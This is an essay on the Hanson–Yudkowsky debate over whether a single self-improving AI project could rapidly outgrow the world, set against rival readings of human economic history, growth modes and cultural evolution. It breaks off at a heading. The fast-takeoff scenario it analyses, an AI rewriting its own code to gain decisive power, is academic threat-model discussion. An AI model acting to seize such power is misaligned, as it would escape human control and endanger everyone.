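# Accumulated Knowledge or Raw Intelligence: The Hanson–Yudkowsky Dispute over Human Power and AI Takeoff

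## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Since 2008 they have disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world combined. Underlying this dispute is a disagreement about why humans became so much more powerful than any other animal. Hanson credits accumulated knowledge, together with the institutions and trade that preserve and spread it, while Yudkowsky credits the general intelligence of the human brain, which produced that knowledge.

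Hanson and Yudkowsky conducted most of the dispute in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared when it began, in some fifty posts, a few of them by guests. On 29 June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The audience leaned towards Yudkowsky before the debate, by 45 votes to 40, and towards Hanson afterwards, by 33 to 32, with many more people undecided. MIRI then collected the posts and a transcript of the live debate in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), along with a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky on the economics of self-improving AI.

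Both men kept writing about the subject. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a 2014 post by Hanson and a 2017 exchange about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Hanson returned to the debate in 2019 and 2022, according to the notes to Hanson and Hanania's podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*. Yudkowsky's fullest recent statement of his fears is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

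### The scenario in dispute

A *takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, and a hard takeoff is much quicker. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* notes that people often use *foom* casually as a synonym for takeoff. In the debate, the term referred more narrowly to a *local intelligence explosion*, in which one AI or one project improves itself until it exceeds everyone else put together.

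Before the debate, the mathematician I. J. Good had reasoned that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a smarter one, which could build a smarter one still. Yudkowsky pictured this happening to what he called, borrowing the phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team finds some deep insights, combines them with published research, and builds an AI that can rewrite its own program. Within weeks or even hours, the AI can produce technology that would have taken humans decades. (He later allowed that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.) Hanson describes the scenario in much the same way, so the two are at least arguing about the same thing. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a single system and its small team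 start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find a big innovation in software architecture.

Hanson objects to the word "local". *Locality* is the degree to which gains stay with the project that makes them. When a laboratory finds a better way to train its AI, locality is high if it can keep the method to itself and use it to find the next one, and low if rivals can copy the method within a month or rent the result. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of foom attacked its speed, whereas Hanson attacked its locality.

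The basement version has since lost much of its support. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay by a writer who still holds a view close to Yudkowsky's, says most AI safety researchers' opinions of it range from extraordinarily unlikely to already refuted by events. But the question of locality applies equally to a company with a hundred thousand chips.

### What they agree on

The dispute is narrower than its length suggests. On 18 November 2008 Hanson listed seven points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree:

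- Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserved attention already.
- Programmers might write it by hand, using a few big insights and many little ones, or might emulate real human brains, that is, reproduce their workings on a computer.
- It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
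- Many people say silly things about the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
- Mathematics and deep insights can be powerful compared with trend-fitting and crude analogies.
- Long historical trends hint at the future, but only weakly.
- Some people should be working out how to make machine intelligences "friendly".

Hanson wrote the list, but Yudkowsky disputed none of it in the reply printed in the book. He only declined credit for the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he attributed to Good. The two differed modestly over method, with Hanson expecting brain emulations to come first and Yudkowsky expecting hand-written AI.

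They also agree that growth could speed up enormously. In a later restatement, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, Hanson wrote that the world economy will probably enter a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries. After that, it might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. At the live debate, he even said that somebody should be working on Yudkowsky's scenario, though in 2008 he had given it a chance of under 1% and estimated that Yudkowsky gave it over 10%.

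Speed and locality are still somewhat related. When an audience member pressed them in 2011, both men agreed that a faster jump in one project's ability makes a local explosion more likely if everything else keeps its old pace. But Hanson expects everything else to speed up too. He pointed out that if the world economy doubles every month, a jump that takes a year no longer counts as fast.

Whether an intelligence explosion is near is a separate question, which other people are still debating. In November 2026, the forecaster Ege Erdil put the odds of one before 2029 at about 20%, while fellow forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put them at more than 50%, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Someone could agree with Kokotajlo about timing and with Hanson about locality.

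### Content and architecture

Towards the end of the 2008 exchange, in a post called "Wrapping Up", Hanson wrote that the real disagreement was over locality. He traced it to the distinction between a system's *content*, meaning its small modular features, and its *architecture*, meaning its most important and least modular features. A feature is modular if someone can add, remove or swap it without redesigning the rest. In a mind, content is the many separate facts, skills, routines and strategies, while architecture is the few deep design features that govern how the mind learns and thinks.

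Hanson then imagined a world in which architecture matters little. In this world, many AI developers sell to customers, follow common standards and share content, and their systems improve mostly by adding more content. The AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project would get far ahead, because they all draw on the same content.

Hanson thought a local explosion would require a run of powerful architectural insights. If each insight doubled a system's effectiveness, giving the project just enough extra power to find the next, twenty of them would multiply effectiveness by about a million (2^20). Hanson judged that even this would be nowhere near enough to overtake the world, so there would have to be more insights, or stronger ones. He had looked for such a run in AI research and had mostly found old architectural ideas in new arrangements.

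Yudkowsky answered a few days later with a list of his positions. He wrote that intelligence "is about being able to learn lots of things", which he distinguished from knowing lots of things. He meant *raw intelligence*, the general ability to learn, reason and invent. He added that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights.

Hanson and Yudkowsky classify the features of a mind differently, which confuses a good deal of the debate. Hanson sorts features by how many there are and how easily they can be separated, while Yudkowsky sorts them by what they do. If the ability to learn rested on a hundred thousand small tricks, Yudkowsky would be right that it makes a mind powerful, and Hanson would still be right that no single team was going to find all the tricks. Hanson came close to making this point in 2011, when he told Yudkowsky that architecture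 in a million little pieces is really content. Yudkowsky also counts some knowledge as architecture, such as knowing to look for causes in one's surroundings. Evidence that learning ability matters a great deal therefore favors a local explosion only if that ability is also compact enough for one team to discover.

### The two chains of inference

Hanson bases his forecast on history. He wrote that we inherit a store of innovations in our cells, our minds, and the working habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Most of it is content, and most of it built up steadily. In his account, humans surpassed other animals because they could pass on what they learned. He treats "intelligence" as a loose name for a vast range of abilities, rather like "betterness", and thinks a mind is capable because it has a lot of good things in it. He also cites economists' studies of innovation, which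 find that most value comes from many small improvements by many builders and users. Firms usually fail to keep such improvements secret. A machine that begins with almost nothing would therefore have to out-learn the whole world, and he doubts that any discovery about architecture could make it so good at learning.

Yudkowsky told the audience at the Jane Street debate that intelligence is the source of technology, so a change to intelligence affects everything that intelligence makes. He thinks relatively few principles lie behind intelligence. He guessed at the debate that researchers needed about ten more big insights, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred.

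Yudkowsky admitted that this was largely intuition, but he argued that the brain's design cannot be very complicated because human DNA holds only about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which he considered junk. This is a fair point about what evolution built in, but the size of the genome doesn't limit what a person learns between birth and middle age, which is where Hanson finds much of human power.

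From there Yudkowsky argues that an AI which can work on its own design will use each improvement to find the next, with little help from anyone else. He thinks a handful of programmers can teach it at first, and that it can later learn by reading the internet. Hanson thinks a newcomer stays behind because it lacks the world's stock of knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it can readily acquire that knowledge. If Yudkowsky is right, Hanson could be correct about where human power came from and still be wrong about AI.

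They also disagree about hardware. A computer chip runs at around two billion cycles a second and a neuron at around two hundred, and Yudkowsky counts this among the reasons to expect a large jump. Hanson accepts the figures but doesn't think they support a local explosion, because every competing team has chips and an explosion can be local only if one team has an advantage the others lack. Hanson seems to me to have the better argument about locality, although a fast chip would still magnify any lead a team already had. Yudkowsky himself asked to separate the question of whether a vastly more capable mind is possible from the question of whether one project would get there alone.

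Even if Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about the past, their forecasts could still differ. Hanson grants that something happened to humans and that it may have involved a change of architecture. He asks how many more such changes are still to come.

### Minds and cities

Hanson gave his best illustration after the main exchange, in a February 2010 post about New York. He cites an analysis that valued the land in and around the city, a little under 2,800 square miles, at $5.5 trillion in 2002. He estimated that this was over 30% of the total for all developed countries (his own figures give about 27%, but the difference barely affects his point). People pay so much because of how the city is organized. They expect to meet other people there and to gain from it. Yet nobody deeply understands why it works, and much of the layout dates from the age of horses and typewriters.

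Hanson compared minds to cities, which work by getting lots of details right. He imagined some very clever people discovering a mathematical theory of cities and using it to design a far better one. Everybody moves in, and the designers spend the profits on improving the theory until they are rich enough to conquer the world. Nobody worries about this, he argued, because nobody believes in such a theory. He saw minds, too, as huge structures whose parts depend on each other in intricate ways, and which "best improve gradually".

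Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a function, and that you can ask what makes it run. He also compared the brain to a body with one large heart rather than a hundred small ones scattered around it.

A mind may differ from a city in other ways too. Part of New York's advantage is that people already live there. Perfect streets in the desert would be worth very little until people came, but a well-designed mind needs no residents. Software can also be copied overnight, unlike New York. Copying would help a new AI catch up, but it would help the AI's rivals just as much.

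Two of Hanson's own claims are also in some tension. He argues that improvements spread between projects because content is modular, and that redesign fails because the parts of a mind are so entangled. But the more entangled the parts are, the less likely it is that a part from one AI will work in another, and the more the gains will stay with the project that made them. Hanson's comparison of minds to cities illustrates his view but cannot show that it is right, since whether minds resemble cities is what is in dispute.

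### Why the argument turns to human history

In 2008 there was no self-improving AI to examine, so both men looked for evidence in the one case of runaway power they had, humanity's. Much of that evidence concerns *cumulative culture*, or knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. The builders of steam engines, for example, relied on metalworking, measurement and arithmetic that they had learned from others, who had also learned most of it from others. Hanson concedes that chimpanzees have some culture, but thinks they have too little for this kind of growth to start.

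The other term is the *Holocene*, roughly the last 11,700 years, which includes the rise of farming, cities, writing and industry. Yudkowsky holds that human brains have hardly changed over the past few thousand years, and Hanson's account does not require that they did. Yet what people could do with those brains changed enormously. Hanson takes this as evidence of the power of the knowledge that people hold and share. Yudkowsky thinks it shows what brains of constant ability can achieve over time, and that we can learn little from it about what happens when someone improves intelligence itself.

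## The historical record as Hanson reads it: growth from shared innovations

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) was Hanson's attempt, ten years before the debate, to measure how human power grew. His measure was *world product*, the total value of the goods and services people produce in a year. He argued that its history divides into a few long periods, which he called *growth modes*, and that the economy grew at a roughly steady exponential rate within each one. At a steady exponential rate, the economy doubles in a fixed time, so each mode can be described by its doubling time.

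### Three growth modes

Nobody recorded world product before modern times, so Hanson started from estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had multiplied other scholars' population figures by an estimate of income per person. Income per person changed little for most of history, because when people learned to produce more food, the population usually grew enough to consume the extra. For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long relied on a single source from 1960. Hanson replaced its figures with two newer ones, about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

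He fitted two models to them. The first adds exponential curves together, as if an old economy and a new one grew side by side. The new one starts tiny but grows faster, so it eventually dwarfs the old. This model needs four curves to fit well, and Hanson had trouble saying what one of them represented. That curve doubles every 58 years and dominates from about 1730 to 1903. It seems to be needed only because the change to industry was slower than a simple sum of exponentials can produce.

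The second model, which Hanson preferred, has three curves and joins them with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and a sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. When a is 1 the formula is a plain sum. A larger a makes the change sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson explained that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labor, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow.

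In 2008 he restated the argument for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with rounder numbers and one important difference.

| Mode | Doubling time, 2000 paper | Speed-up over the mode before | Doubling time, 2008 article | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times | about 900 years | about 250 times |
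| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times | about 15 years | about 60 times |

The difference is in the last row. Fifteen years is roughly the world economy's doubling time when Hanson wrote. The 6.3 years comes from the three-curve model, which puts the world in the middle of a long, slow transition, with growth still rising.

### The next mode

Hanson asked what would happen if the economy changed mode again and the next jump resembled the earlier ones. The economy's current doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. If the next mode sped up growth by the same factor as farming did, the economy would double every 1.3 weeks. If it sped up growth by the same factor as industry did, the economy would double every 2.3 weeks. Hanson also made a comparison with growth before humans. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, so the foraging economy grew roughly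 155 times as fast as brains had. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of 2.1 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision of the predicted doubling time depends on starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years. With the 15 years used in the 2008 article, a 250-fold speed-up gives a new doubling time of about three weeks, and a 60-fold speed-up gives three months. The article itself predicts a week to a month, which is closer to what its ratios yield from 6.3 years. Hanson's four-curve model, which fits the data almost as well, gives anything from 18 days to four years.

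Growth since 2000 also counts against the 6.3-year doubling time, because it has not sped up as the three-curve model requires. In that model, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, when the growth rate should be halfway between the two, or a doubling every 12.6 years. According to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. De Long's series includes an allowance for new and better goods, but adding it would only cut the 19 years to about 16.

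Hanson was less sure about when the next mode would arrive. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of animal brain size gives 2072, and another way of counting gives dates between 2067 and 2120. When he tested the models on data up to 1900, the three-curve model gave an industrial crossover of 2060 instead of 2020, but nearly the same doubling time, 6.4 years. He concluded that the timing was less reliable than the rates. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

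Hanson reasoned that whatever set off such a jump would have to affect nearly everything people do. Farming, mining, energy and transportation are each too small a part of a rich economy, but wages for human labor make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. In the 2008 article he therefore looked to machines that can do most human mental work, most likely copies of human brains running on computers. Factories could turn out such workers much faster than parents and schools can, and the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows. Hanson's forecast of extremely fast growth doesn't require these machines to have more raw intelligence than people.

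In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky objected to making the same forecast whatever the next big invention might be. If it were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. But he saw no reason why a self-improving AI, thinking millions of times faster than people, should keep to a doubling time of one month. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, an average over whatever the next innovation turned out to be, and that different innovations might well bring different rates. That answers the objection, but it also makes the forecast of little use for predicting growth from self-improving AI in particular.

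### How far the figures can be trusted

The foraging mode has the weakest support. Its doubling time comes from a population that grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million in two million years, which takes between eight and nine doublings. David Roodman, in a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, checked two early population figures that Hanson used. The first, 10,000, is a genetic estimate that counts only people with descendants alive today, so the full population may have been much larger. The second, half a million, appears to be an arithmetical error. Its source, the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, assumed 34.5 million square kilometers of inhabited land and 0.28 people per square kilometer, which gives about 9.7 million people. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily agreed that there was probably a mistake.

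If there were 9.65 million people in 750,000 BC, the population was larger then than at the dawn of farming, so it did not grow steadily through the foraging era. Roodman went back to the 1960 figures that Hanson had discarded, which imply a doubling about every 205,000 years. That is close to Hanson's number, but both rest on guesses that happen to be similar.

The farming era is not much better documented. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traced the standard population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. De Long used the same estimates, so Hanson's farming mode rests on them too. But the economy doubled seven or eight times in the farming era, and a population figure wrong by a factor of two at one end would add or remove only one doubling. The average growth rate is therefore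 fairly reliable. It is less certain that growth was steady throughout the era, which it must have been for farming to count as one of Hanson's modes.

Another problem is the small number of cases. Three modes provide only two speed-ups, and the third comparison is between brain size and the size of an economy, which Hanson acknowledged aren't directly comparable. Two cases are too few to show how much speed-ups vary.

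Roodman fitted the record without any modes. In his model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential at a fixed rate. If B is above zero, growth keeps accelerating, and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. Roodman also let random shocks push the economy around, since an epidemic or a change of climate might delay an invention by centuries. His preferred estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. The median date for infinity is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. It might speed up enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

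Hanson had tried a curve of this kind, and it fitted much worse than his own, with an average error of 10% against less than 2%. But his models have eight adjustable numbers, while the simple accelerating curve has about three, and extra numbers nearly always improve a fit. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, and added that three exponentials fit the figures since 1500 terribly. Accelerating curves also have a poor record. Hanson's version reached infinity in 2004, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published one for population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

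Roodman's model fits poorly at the point where Hanson's theory predicts a change of mode. World product exceeded the model's predictions by growing margins in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below them. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman granted that growth may accelerate in episodes, but he did not think this made the future any calmer. Hanson's method puts the next mode's doubling time at days or weeks, and Roodman pointed out that the mode after that could arrive within days and double the economy in seconds. (Hanson's own ratios imply a doubling time of roughly one to three hours.) With either figure, Hanson's series of growth modes leads to much the same outcome as Roodman's curve.

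Garfinkel was unconvinced by the smooth curve. He found almost no evidence that the industrial revolution continued an older trend, and thought a one-off transition fitted the evidence at least as well. He considered Hanson's series of exponentials the neatest alternative, but thought it more likely that growth before industry was irregular and kept low by whatever limited people at the time. If so, there were no regular growth modes to extrapolate from, and Garfinkel concluded that there is less reason to expect another explosion than people suppose.

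Given these disagreements, Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks and his dates can't be relied on. Growth may have come in steps, but the data are too poor to show it. Every fit still shows the enormous acceleration of the last few centuries, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls undisputed in *A note on historical economic growth*. That may be enough for the dispute with Yudkowsky, because Hanson's main claim is about what caused the acceleration and doesn't require the curve to have any particular shape.

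### What sped growth up

Hanson set out his causes in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, a post of June 2008. He thought farming began when people had accumulated enough knowledge about managing plants and animals. Before that, a band had to keep moving to find food. Each discovery about seeds, soil or herds made it a little easier to stay put, and at some point the total was enough to live on the plants near one place. He rejected the idea that writing was behind it, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farming. (Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant this, and put writing late in his own account of farming.)

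Hanson guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists who worked the way scientists do. He didn't think the key was scientific thinking, which had appeared in many times and places without being much use by itself. A specialist in lenses or pumps needs other specialists to learn from and customers to pay for the work, and a small, scattered economy has too few of both. The networks could form once the farming economy had become large and dense enough.

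His growth paper contains some evidence for this. If a new mode starts out as a small part of the old economy, something in the old economy should already have been growing at the new rate. Hanson found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. Two and a half centuries later, the whole economy was doubling at that rate. He said this supported his idea "only weakly", and he was right to be cautious. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, and with several measures to choose from, there is a good chance that one will match.

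Historians have other explanations. Garfinkel summarizes one by the economic historian Robert Allen, in which expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Allen puts organized research near the end of this process, whereas Hanson would put it near the beginning. But neither account requires a new kind of brain. The strongest part of Hanson's case is the claim that people's minds stayed much the same while economic growth sped up more than fiftyfold.

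Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, also observed that whatever was new about the first humans made the population they could support grow faster, but did not immediately make it larger. He thought the same was true of farming and industry.

A one-time gain points to a different cause than a lasting rise in the growth rate. If a better brain had only made each forager better at finding food, the same land would soon have fed more people, but growth would then have returned to its old pace. For growth to stay faster, improvements have to keep coming faster than before. Hanson inferred that the key to all three transitions was a better way of spreading innovations. In his growth paper he had already contrasted the older spread of seeds and tools from neighbor to neighbor with the newer spread of knowledge among specialists who write to each other. An innovation that stays in one valley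 may die out there, but once it spreads, many people can use it and improve on it. Hanson added that if the human brain did gain a new architectural feature, its main effect must have been to help innovations spread.

This inference is weaker than it looks. Hanson's models use smooth exponential curves, and each new one starts out tiny, so the models could not have shown a sudden jump in level even if one had occurred. For the time before 10,000 BC he had only the two doubtful population figures, which could not reveal a tripling that took ten thousand years. The growth rate would also rise if people invented more, even if they got no better at sharing. It is reasonable to look beyond the brain to explain farming and industry, because the brain had hardly changed, but not to explain the first humans. Hanson wrote in 2008 that he didn't know enough about them to comment. Garfinkel thinks biological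 evolution may have driven growth for most of the foraging era. If so, changing brains account for part of the growth in the longest of Hanson's three modes.

Hanson's history also fits poorly with his belief in gradual improvement. In the 2008 article he argues that large systems improve smoothly because their gains come from many small innovations, and that the world economy, as the largest system, should improve most smoothly. But in the same article he says that a handful of extremely rare innovations changed everything, and that they were far more potent than fire, writing or computers. His account of farming shows how both can be true, since many small gains can add up until they cross a threshold. Growth still changes suddenly at a threshold, though, and the growth record doesn't rule out another one in the design of minds.

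### From heritage to cultural evolution

Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson generalized this account in *Two Visions Of Heritage*. He arranged the inherited store of innovations in layers, from cells up to industry. The older layers grow more slowly, so people switch to newer ones when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Hanson expected this to continue. People might exchange biological brains for computer hardware while keeping the contents of their minds, and later move those contents into new architectures. He argued that each new layer adds to the ones beneath it and keeps using them. Minds are one of these layers, so the brain still matters in his account.

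Hanson contrasted this with the view he attributed to Yudkowsky, that a self-improving AI "reinvents everything from scratch using only its architecture and raw data" and has little use for what earlier minds or cultures learned. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't represent his views "even poorly", then changed the subject to whether Hanson minded human values being replaced. Hanson offered to correct any errors Yudkowsky pointed out. The contrast is therefore a better guide to Hanson's views than to Yudkowsky's.

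In recent years Hanson has made the claim about human power more bluntly. The line "Humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it" introduces his interview with the podcast host Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He uses "cultural evolution" to mean natural selection working on behavior that people copy from each other. Groups try different ways of living, successful ways spread, and groups with bad ones shrink or die out. Ivan's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, traces the premise to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who credits humanity's success to our ability to copy others, especially people with prestige. Hanson builds on that theory, so his recent writing adds little independent evidence for it.

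Hanson's newer claim is that this process can fail. He thinks it needs plenty of variety, strong selection, and surroundings and a culture that don't change too fast. He thinks these conditions still hold for technology and business practices, which individuals can vary easily and where innovation is at record rates, but no longer for shared norms, such as those about marriage and raising children. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones and then into one worldwide elite culture, while wealth and peace made it rare for any culture to die. Norms therefore drift without correction, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. *When Culture Stops Evolving*, another interview, dates the failure to the last three centuries, which is also when the economy grew fastest. Cultural drift was still Hanson's main subject in the autumn of 2026, when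 he published posts such as "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift".

This has changed his forecast. In 2000 he expected the economy to enter a much faster growth mode within a century. He now expects the population to shrink and innovation to stop in about 50 to 100 years, unless cheap human-level AI arrives in time to replace the missing people, which he doubts. Ivan thinks he is too pessimistic about this, given recent progress in AI.

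Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two of the founders of research on cultural evolution, reject the link between population and innovation. In an interview that Ivan quotes, they argue that because of universities and research institutions, progress depends much less on population size than it did when villagers learned from their neighbors. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. Yet Boyd and Richerson's argument resembles Hanson's explanation of industry, that growth sped up because specialists found a better way to share what they knew.

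## The historical record as Yudkowsky reads it: one brain behind every advance

Hanson (2008), in *Setting the Stage*, traced much of the disagreement to the concepts each man relied on. He took his own from economists who study growth, whereas he thought Yudkowsky had developed his himself and had not yet tested them on a wide range of events. The most important of Yudkowsky's concepts is *optimization*, which means hitting a small target in a very large space of possibilities. A car's parts, put together at random, would almost never form a working vehicle, so whatever produced the car must have done a great deal of optimization. People optimize when they design machines, and natural selection does so when it produces cats. While Hanson tracked history by population and output, Yudkowsky wanted to know what was doing the optimizing and how well it did it.

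### The protected level

In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", a June 2008 post, Yudkowsky distinguished whatever does the optimizing from the things it optimizes. Natural selection is a fairly simple process in which creatures vary and some leave more offspring than others. It can produce something far more complicated, such as a cat, and each new adaptation makes others possible, but none of them changes how natural selection works. Natural selection is therefore the *protected level*, the part of a process that does the improving but does not itself improve.

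On rare occasions, something does change the protected level. Yudkowsky's standard example is sex, which changed how natural selection itself works. It allowed two useful mutations that arose in different creatures to come together in one offspring instead of staying in separate lines of descent.

Animal brains also optimize, but for most of their history they made little lasting difference. What a cat learns disappears when the cat dies. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but neither can work out how to build the other's. Humans can invent a huge range of things and pass on their skills, first through speech and later through writing. This made the human brain an optimizer that could rival natural selection. The brain also became a protected level, since science builds on science while the brain doing the work has the same main parts as the brains of the first farmers. Yudkowsky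 treated human intelligence as roughly constant over the last ten thousand years. He knew of the economic historian Gregory Clark's suggestion that some populations evolved more industrious habits between 1200 and 1800, but thought that, even if true, it would amount to adjusting a few settings in the brain.

Yudkowsky did not think that science and other ways of training the mind had done much to change this. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, did not start thinking that way.

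Progress can still be fast on this account. Yudkowsky compared history to someone jumping between islands, reaching better and better ones with the same legs because good islands tend to lie near better ones. He also accepted that growth can accelerate exponentially with no change to the protected level, because people who know more have more opportunities to learn. Yudkowsky would therefore expect the acceleration Hanson measured even if the brain stayed constant, so that acceleration alone can't settle their dispute.

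### Five levels, from the brain to a bridge

Later in 2008, Yudkowsky divided the work behind any human achievement into five levels. His example was a bridge, filled out a little here.

| Level | What it covers | In the case of a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection produces a brain that can picture things that don't exist yet |
| Cognitive | The workings of the brain, mostly hidden from its owner | An engineer looks at a drawing and notices that one support seems too thin |
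| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | The engineer knows to calculate the load and test a sample |
| Knowledge | What people have found out | How gravity works, and how much weight steel can support |
| Object level | The particular problem | A bridge across this river |

He admitted that the boundaries are partly arbitrary, but each level shapes the ones below it. A better table of steel strengths helps people who build with steel. A better way of running experiments improves that table, as well as the tables for concrete and the doses of medicines. A better brain might improve the experiments and everything that follows from them. In recorded history, people have changed only the bottom three levels.

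Yudkowsky thought people overlook the cognitive level because they cannot watch it at work. An engineer can explain the calculation, but not how the brain turned lines on paper into the idea of a bridge. When people ask why one bridge stood and another fell, they look at the steel and the calculations because those differed. They overlook the visual cortex because it was much the same in both engineers. This is a fair warning against explaining history by what changed, but it doesn't show how much the cognitive level could be improved or what improving it would do.

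Hanson questioned why changes to the mind should be treated as a special category. He pointed out that many innovations let people deliberately change things they previously had to accept, and that each of these makes further growth easier. Yudkowsky answered that using farm surpluses to support inventors is different from a program rewriting its own code, and that people have to acknowledge the two are different things before they can argue about whether they behave alike. That is reasonable, but a change higher up the table is not always a bigger one. Coffee acts directly on the brain, for example, but a new way of making steel has done more for bridge building.

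### From sowing to writing

In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't thought of farming when he was considering major innovations. In his account, evolution had already supplied language, a general grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to plan well ahead. Someone with these abilities notices that seeds put in the ground become plants, realizes that this could be useful in six months, and tells friends and children. Yudkowsky gave the discovery itself no direct significance for optimization, since it changed what people ate rather than how they made discoveries.

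In some places, farming then supported a hundred times as many people as foraging had. The farmers ate worse than the foragers, and Yudkowsky allowed that hunger might have made each of them think slightly worse. As farming skills improved, people grew more than they needed. Tax collectors took the surplus, which paid for governments, cities and, "above all, professional specialization". People in the cities then invented writing. In November, he added trade as a second route to writing. Farmers who stay in one place can trade repeatedly with the same people, which leads to debts that somebody has to record.

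Population growth is the largest numerical change in this history, but Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing and telephones. He considered having one person spend a lifetime on a subject a bigger advance than having a hundred farmers think about it now and then. A specialist can get past the first few obvious ideas, which the farmers may each have to rediscover. Writing lets the specialist's successor begin where the specialist stopped.

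He gave a further reason during an argument about research. Each generation builds on the best ideas of the last, so progress needs many rounds, and a larger population mainly improves the best idea within each round. Ten thousand researchers working for a year cannot replace a hundred working for a century, although the total labor is the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and each person has one idea. A hundredfold increase in people, from 100 to 10,000, then raises the best idea on average from about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to only about 3.9.

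This reasoning works best when everyone is working on the same problem. Early farmers faced many different problems because crops, soils and animals varied from place to place, and a hundred times as many people could work on far more of them at once. If the solutions then spread, innovation may grow nearly in proportion to population. How much Yudkowsky can discount population therefore depends partly on how well innovations spread, which Hanson emphasizes.

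Hanson still doubted that writing was the main cause, though he accepted it as part of the chain of changes. He explained that he used "farming" to mean whatever made growth speed up at about that time. He thought specialization was a more promising candidate, though he found it hard to see as the answer.

The dates support Hanson on writing, at least for the beginning of the farming era. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago, roughly 6,000 years after farming began in the region. But the population figures for those millennia are too poor to show whether growth sped up when farming began or only when the first cities appeared. If growth sped up only with the cities, specialists and writing would look much more important.

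Yudkowsky's and Hanson's accounts of history are closer than their dispute suggests. Yudkowsky begins with the brain, which made language and planning possible, and explains later advances by surpluses, taxes, trade and records. Hanson also credits such things, and he explained industry by networks of specialists similar to the specialists in Yudkowsky's account. They disagree about what to conclude from the same kind of brain being behind every advance.

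### The argument over testability

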